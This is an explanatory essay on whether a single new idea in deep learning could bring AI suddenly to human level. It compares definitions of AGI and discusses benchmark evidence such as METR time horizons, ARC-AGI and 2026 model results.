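# How close AI is to human level, and whether one new idea in deep learning could close the gap suddenly

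## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a computer system that matches a capable adult across the full range of mental tasks. Since about 2010, most of the leading work towards it has relied on deep learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best-known products of deep learning are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found in February that leading systems did well on hard tests but still failed at some basic tasks. People disagree about whether such systems have already reached human level and, if not, when any system will.

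One argument in that dispute goes roughly like this. Today's systems do well on whatever resembles their training and badly on concepts unrelated to it, so they seem to be missing just one ability. Clever ideas have advanced deep learning before, and one more might supply that ability. Nobody can predict when someone will have that idea, so human-level AI could arrive with little warning, next year or in thirty years.

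### The argument in steps

Four premises lead to two conclusions:

1. Current AI systems are below human level.
2. What they chiefly lack is adaptability: the ability to learn and handle tasks or concepts unlike those met in training, from little experience.
3. One change to deep learning could supply that ability.
4. Nobody can say when someone will find the change.
5. Therefore human-level AI could arrive suddenly.
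6. Therefore forecasts of its arrival should be wide, with the probability spread over many years.

The essay *Continual Learning* makes nearly the whole argument, but does not claim that a single idea would be enough. It defines continual learning as the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience without losing what one knew before. It treats this ability as a precondition of general intelligence, finds no measurable progress towards it, and concludes that any confident timeline is an illusion because there is no trend to extend. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, does hold something like the single-idea view. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that the human brain proves such an algorithm exists. He means a different class of learning algorithm, which is much more than a tweak.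 Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects it to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. His guess at the date is "probably 5–25 years".

The argument's conclusions about sudden arrival and wide forecasts depend on different premises. A sudden arrival requires that one change be enough, while wide forecasts require only that at least one necessary discovery can't be dated, and it matters little whether there is one or several. A post titled *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If that list is right, solving adaptability alone would not be enough, and a sudden arrival becomes less likely. Forecasts would stay wide but move later, because human-level AI would have to wait for the last of the six to be solved.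 AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* identifies two main gaps, visual processing and continual learning, and describes both as tractable. If so, forecasts would also narrow, because forecasters can extrapolate from steady progress on known problems.

If people could predict, at least roughly, when discoveries will happen, forecasts of human-level AI would narrow, but its arrival could be just as abrupt. If current systems are already at human level, there is nothing left to forecast and the argument no longer applies.

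Evidence that adaptability is the core problem does not by itself show that one new idea would fix it, because a single ability can depend on several mechanisms. Powered flight, for example, needed wings, a light engine and a means of control. Conversely, a single idea might close several gaps that looked unrelated.

The word "could" is also a difficulty, because almost nobody would deny that a single change might close the gap. People disagree about how probable that is. Someone who puts the probability at 5% can accept every step of the argument and still expect that no single change will close the gap.

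### Networks, weights and tweaks

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and f is the function. Whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights.

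Training sets the weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula measures how wrong that output is. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual method for this calculation is backpropagation, which the 2018 essay *Brains and backprop* describes as sending the error signal from the output back through the layers. Repeating these adjustments over an enormous number of examples turns a network with random weights into a useful one.

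A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, and training adjusts its weights to make such results more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result automatically, such as a proof or a program that has tests. Reasoning models are language models that have learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

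After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains it again. The model can still use whatever appears in the current session without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Anything that has to outlast the session goes into the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. This limitation is the basis for the complaint about adaptability. *Continual Learning* calls stored notes a workaround that creates an illusion of memory, and gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

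In this debate, a tweak is a change of method. It may alter the architecture (how the units connect), the training objective (what counts as an error or earns a reward), the memory, or how people use the model at run time. Scaling means keeping much the same method and adding computation, data and weights. Run-time changes can have a large effect. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went from 62.7% to 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar games when the harness let it keep its reasoning between moves. The weights were the same in both runs.

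The line between tweaks and scaling is blurry. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) sorted the innovations behind two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, into six categories. Changes to architecture or to the training process are plainly tweaks. But two other categories, methods for spreading training over many machines and experiments on how to divide a growing budget, are meant to make scaling work.

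Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefit of a new idea can depend on how much computation is used. They measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, so a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. Most of the changes they tested had gains of less than 2. The big exception was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. That gain grew with the amount of computation, so an important idea can look only modestly useful until it is tested at a larger scale.

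People also disagree about how large an advance must be to count as a new idea. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models, including the transformer (2017) and letting models reason before answering (2024). A commenter on *Brains and backprop* recalled asking a researcher how many nontrivial theoretical insights separated the field from superintelligent AI. The researcher answered "plausibly zero or one" and added that there had been none since the 1980s. By that standard, the transformer was only a tweak. How bold it is to claim that one more idea would be enough therefore depends on what counts as an idea.

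### Three definitions of human level

Whether current systems fall short of human level depends on how it is defined. The definition closest to the everyday meaning is about breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to divide cognition into ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. Each area counts for a tenth of the score, and only a system that scores 100% qualifies as AGI. The definition excludes physical skills.

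OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system has to be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing each step. How it acquired its skills doesn't matter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer company principles that put less emphasis on AGI.

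François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, looks instead at how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares this approach with the others and argues that three such measures are different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

A system trained on detailed records of every common office job might keep accounts, draft contracts, write software and answer customers without supervision, and do it better than the staff it replaces. If those jobs made up most of the economy's value, the system would meet the charter's definition. But if its weights were fixed and its harness saved nothing, it would score zero for long-term memory storage and could not get above 90% on the breadth test. It would also fail on efficiency of learning if it needed ten thousand rounds to play a new card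 game decently and a person needed only twenty. A machine that learned as quickly as a bright child, and knew about as much as one, would do well on efficiency but at first be of little use to an employer.

Some would deny that the office system could exist. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that every job requires judgment and skills learned on the job, so no predefined set of skills could automate even one job. If he is right, a system would have to be adaptable to meet the economic definition. His claim is empirical, and it is false if enough work is regular enough to train AI for in advance.

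The claim that AI systems mainly lack adaptability also means different things depending on the definition. Under Chollet's approach, it is nearly true by definition, because he measures only how efficiently a system learns new things. On the breadth test, learning and handling the unfamiliar belong mainly to two of the ten areas, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and a system could fall short in the other eight. An argument that takes its evidence of a gap from one definition and its forecast from another is using "human level" in two different senses.

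The meaning of AGI is unsettled in public debate too. At the launch of Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Two weeks later, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, but that by others AI still lacked essential faculties. He attributed part of the problem to generality and level being separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

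### Three things people call a jump

"Sudden" is as ambiguous as "human-level". It can describe the arrival of a new idea, a jump in measured capability, or a jump in effects on the world, and these may happen years apart.

ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on the transformer, came five years after it. Alexander points out that most of that time went into scaling up, and he expects a shorter wait next time because the computing power already exists. His point holds only if the next idea can use the hardware that the laboratories own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why a lack of computation can limit the gain from a new idea. A common simplification sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. In the paper's alternative, capability equals A × T only while A is below T, and stays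 at T² however much further A rises. If T is 10 and a new idea raises A from 5 to 50, capability rises from 50 to 500 under the simple formula but only to 100 under the alternative, where T would have to grow to about 22 for capability to reach 500.

How capable AI is and how much it affects the economy are separate questions. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation. Employers still have to buy a system, fit it into their work and learn when to trust it. Patel largely dismisses this explanation and blames AI's modest economic impact so far on missing abilities. In his view, a real leap in capability would affect the economy fairly soon.

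For the leap in capability there is a usable measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies last substantially updated in 2020, defines a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier trend that arrive at once:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once has a discontinuity of zero (AI Impacts, 2019).

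The answer depends on which quantity one tracks and what trend one assumes. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in what that energy cost. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if growth was already faster than exponential.

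If AI were on trend to reach human level in three years and a new idea got it there tomorrow, AI Impacts would measure a discontinuity of about three years, which is too small for it to count as even moderate. People would still lose three years in which they had expected to prepare.

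## How near are current systems to human level across abilities and work?

The further current systems are from human level, the larger the jump a new idea would have to deliver. Some researchers measure that distance by testing mental abilities one at a time, much as psychologists test people. Others give AI systems work and measure how much of it they finish. The results vary widely, even for a single model, and some of the best-known figures are already old.

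### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, takes its ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which skills go together in a century of human test results. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each area into narrower abilities and describe tasks for each. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 points each, and a tester might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or what net force acts on an object moving at constant velocity. One reasoning task is to work out a sorting rule from feedback alone. Tasks for long-term memory storage include recalling the gist of a story or film seen earlier and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. Speed includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

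| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

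GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It did not improve in memory storage, in retrieving facts without inventing them, or in speed. Of the 43 points it still lacked, only 13 were in memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning, the two areas closest to adaptability. An idea that fully fixed only those two weaknesses would have raised GPT-5's score from 57% to 70%.

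These figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the models they describe several times. A newer model would very probably score higher. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports scores between 96% and 100% on tests of finding details in very long texts, a skill related to working memory. The score for memory storage is harder to guess. OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, now lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier parts of a long job, but whether that earns any points depends on whether the tester counts the harness as part of the system.

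The test, like the human tests it is based on, also assumes that abilities go together. They tend to in people, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a small sample of tasks. But GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, a profile that hardly any person would have. When abilities are this uneven, success on the sampled tasks is weaker evidence about everything the tester left out. Testers also mark the tasks by hand and may add other evaluations of their choice. This makes the test harder to game, but two testers could reasonably give different totals.

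A more basic objection concerns the averaging. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average lets great strength in one area hide total failure in another, although a system with no memory or no reasoning is not general at all. He replaces the average with a family of means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

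Fixing one weakness can look like a small step or a sudden jump, depending on how the tester combines the scores. Suppose a system scores 60% in nine areas and 0% in the tenth. Its ordinary average is (9 × 60 + 0) / 10 = 54%, but its geometric mean is 0, because that mean multiplies the scores together. If the tenth score rises to 30%, the ordinary average rises from 54% to 57%, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to 56%.

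Fourati avoids choosing a single value of p by averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1. On that measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. He is right that an average should not hide a zero in an essential ability, but the precise numbers mean little because they depend on how he treats zeros. To stop a single zero from making the whole score zero, he replaces each one with a floor of one in a million, which gives the system in the example a geometric mean of about 16%. A floor of one in a thousand would give 32%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, but Astra now scores 95% on that test. Whether one missing ability cripples all the others is an empirical question, and GPT-5 could finish many programming tasks that take a professional two hours despite scoring zero for memory storage.

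*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten faculties instead of giving each system a single score. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give a system many unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system beats at each faculty.

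This comparison with real people is the framework's main advantage over the ten-area score. Beating the median person at all ten faculties is harder than it looks, because half of people fall below the median at any given faculty and most fall below it on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median at all ten. They are related, so the true share is higher, but a system that did this would still be well above the ordinary adult.

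So far the framework is a plan for measurement, and the three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, which is the most important faculty to measure for the argument about adaptability. They also recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, and concede that a model then becomes more intelligent when someone gives it better software.

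### The length of task that AI can finish

For work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of task a system can finish, based on how long a human expert needs for the same task. It does not measure how long the system can run unattended.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Longer tasks generally defeat it more often, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

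probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system has a 50% chance of success.

In December 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58. The same curve gives the model a 22% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. But the calculation shows how much a headline horizon depends on the choice of 50%.

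An AI system's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that take people the same amount of time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is evidently only part of what makes it hard for AI.

The error bars on METR's time horizon estimates became very wide in 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for a system to find where it starts to fail, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

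The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and statistical method. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. A later correction to the curve-fitting cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to 4o4 AI, a site that summarises AI research.

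METR's newest results, published on November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no error bars, and METR relied on estimates of how long people would take on the added tasks, so the week is best read as a rough figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

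Even an exact time horizon would not measure human-level ability in general. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He draws partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph covers only software tasks and that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main problem with language models is reliability.

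METR accepts most of this. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project in advance, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert needs in a normal job. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The graph does show rapid improvement on a definite kind of task, so Witkin goes too far when he doubts that we can learn anything of substance from it. But it doesn't measure how much of a job consists of such tasks.

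### Office tasks and paid work

Several newer tests come closer to ordinary office work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it in September 2026, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional assignments. On AutomationBench, where a model must carry out a business process across several applications, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%.

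All these scores come from OpenAI's announcement, which gives each model's best result across its reasoning-time settings. Scores have kept rising since. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

A score of 60% on such a test does not mean the system is 60% of the way to replacing an office worker. OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models, not with people, so we cannot tell from them whether a competent clerk would score 50% or 95%. OSWorld also gives partial credit, although a half-completed form may be useless to an employer.

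One of the November tests also measures reliability directly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reported. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so an employer who can't tell which questions those are has to check every answer.

Independent testers were less impressed with GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI was. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as Sol. Astra also fell in the firm's ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI had changed several published scores after the launch. They attributed this to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different prompts,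 software or computing budgets to get the best result.

The best evidence about paid work comes from OpenAI's own estimates of how often its coding agents finished real research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that the agents also needed close supervision, because work that looked complete could contain serious mistakes.

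These are large gains for seven months. The results are still far below what METR's graph might lead one to expect, since a system with a horizon of a working week should do much better than 46% on a three-hour task. The writer Ramez Naam makes this comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

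Part of this discrepancy arises because the people METR times are new to each task. Someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so an hour on METR's scale may be only six minutes of an expert's time. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. Real tasks are messier, and employees may also give agents a different mix of work from the one METR chose. OpenAI's researchers build these systems and know how to use them, so an accountant or a hospital manager might well get less out of the same agent.

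In July 2026 METR introduced a way to compare AI with human researchers by cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, and people had needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. On small budgets, AI sometimes achieved more than a person for the same money, but people achieved more on larger budgets. The models are now out of date, and the figures for human cost rest largely on interviews with two contributors.

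### Proofs, and work that nobody can check automatically

In mathematics, the best systems are far beyond the capable adult in the definition. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

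Astra had already made progress on prime numbers in September. For more than a decade, the best published result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a term in a formula for unusually large gaps between primes, where the previous term had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems. The same model completed 41% of the business processes in AutomationBench.

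Such results show what systems can do at their best, but little about how often they fail. Failures hardly matter with proofs when a computer can reject every bad one. A system that finds a valid proof once in a thousand independent tries will then almost certainly find one in 5,000 tries. If a person has to judge each attempt, or if nobody can judge it until a year later, the same system is nearly useless.

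Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checking, and a good choice of research direction is much harder to reward than a valid proof. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

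In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It seems clear that there is a gap, but less certain that it is growing, because few measurements of open-ended work go back far enough to show a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

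OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the related gap between benchmark tasks and real work. This check assumes typical lengths of three and six hours for OpenAI's two groups of tasks and fits a curve like METR's to each month's success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tasks, so the gap widened slowly. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Each curve has only two points, so the fit can't be tested, and the 80% figures are far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported. But the October figure is close to Naam's. On this evidence, agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

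Verifiability does not fully explain which tasks AI systems do well. Writing code for running models was among the tasks OpenAI's agents did worst, even though programming is considered easy to verify. In the speed contest, every attempt could be timed, but the agents still found little improvement. Both tasks require understanding a large, heavily optimised system, and an automatic check does not provide that understanding.

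The gap also affects claims about how quickly AI is improving. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but most of its evidence came from programming and mathematics. It warns that tasks that are harder to check may not have improved as fast. METR gave a similar warning about its estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

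### Has AGI already arrived?

Greg Brockman's claim at the launch of Astra was more tentative than some headlines suggested. He imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created, and said, "I think it might be about this model." Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard noted that the company did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived.

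Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave the most telling reply, because Astra's most striking result came on his foundation's test of unfamiliar games. He called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said the foundation was not claiming it was AGI, Live Science reported. Unlike the real world, the games are closed and have fixed rules.

Brockman's claim fails by the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A month after the launch, the company's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in its own laboratory, and OpenAI described humans as "still central to AI development". If agents need that much help in AI research, where their makers have both the motive and the opportunity to use them well, they are unlikely to outperform people across most of the economy.

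Older definitions are more favorable to him. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term AGI for a book, where it meant systems that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation", according to Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg. That definition also requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, but it doesn't require a system to be able to do any minimum share of human jobs, and one could reasonably argue that Astra meets it.

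Applying the breadth test to Astra or its successors would require a new set of scores. A high average would not be enough to pass, since the definition requires full marks in every area, and each new release has still been uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says the November model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback he had seen was negative.

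## Can current systems learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people?

A system can do well on exams and office tasks because its training covered many similar ones. To find out how adaptable it is, testers need to give it tasks its developers could not have prepared it for and measure how much experience it needs to learn them. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to do both. Until 2026, they were some of the best evidence that AI lacked something ordinary people have. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of the newest test, usually in fewer moves than people need.

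### Skill relative to experience

Chollet introduced the first test in 2019 alongside a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Skill by itself proves little, because a developer can buy it with enough training data or simply write it into a program. Chollet's measure is how much skill a system gains on tasks that are hard to anticipate, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. In simplified form:

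intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game, but the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 190. The measure divides by knowledge plus experience, which is 20 units for the first system and 200 for the second, so the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure. If a programmer writes the winning moves into a system, it scores zero however well it plays, because it never has to generalise.

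Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because the full definition depends on the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, and no general method can find that length. As a practical substitute, the tests require only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist when they move or that some things pursue goals. If that makes prior knowledge roughly equal, testers can focus on how much experience each player needs.

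### Two sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to make objects fall as if under gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help with new ones.

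The test remained difficult for years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. In 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next four years but still did badly. Two methods worked in 2024. One was test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each new puzzle and raised contest scores to 53.5%. The other was the reasoning model, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

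ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but had more steps per puzzle, and people needed about five minutes for each. The best contest entry in 2025 solved 24% of the puzzles for 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

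It is doubtful how much of this was adaptability. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times. New puzzles are then no longer hard to anticipate. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of numbers and no mention of colours, correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use.

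Training on one kind of puzzle can give even a much smaller system a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC data. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It is clearly not a general system, although its ARC-AGI-1 score would have been extraordinary in 2023.

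### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched on March 25, 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt says this is a game and the goal is to win, but nothing explains the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

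Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers aimed to exclude any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest that the second was not really new. The Foundation published only 25 games. It keeps 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for its annual contest.

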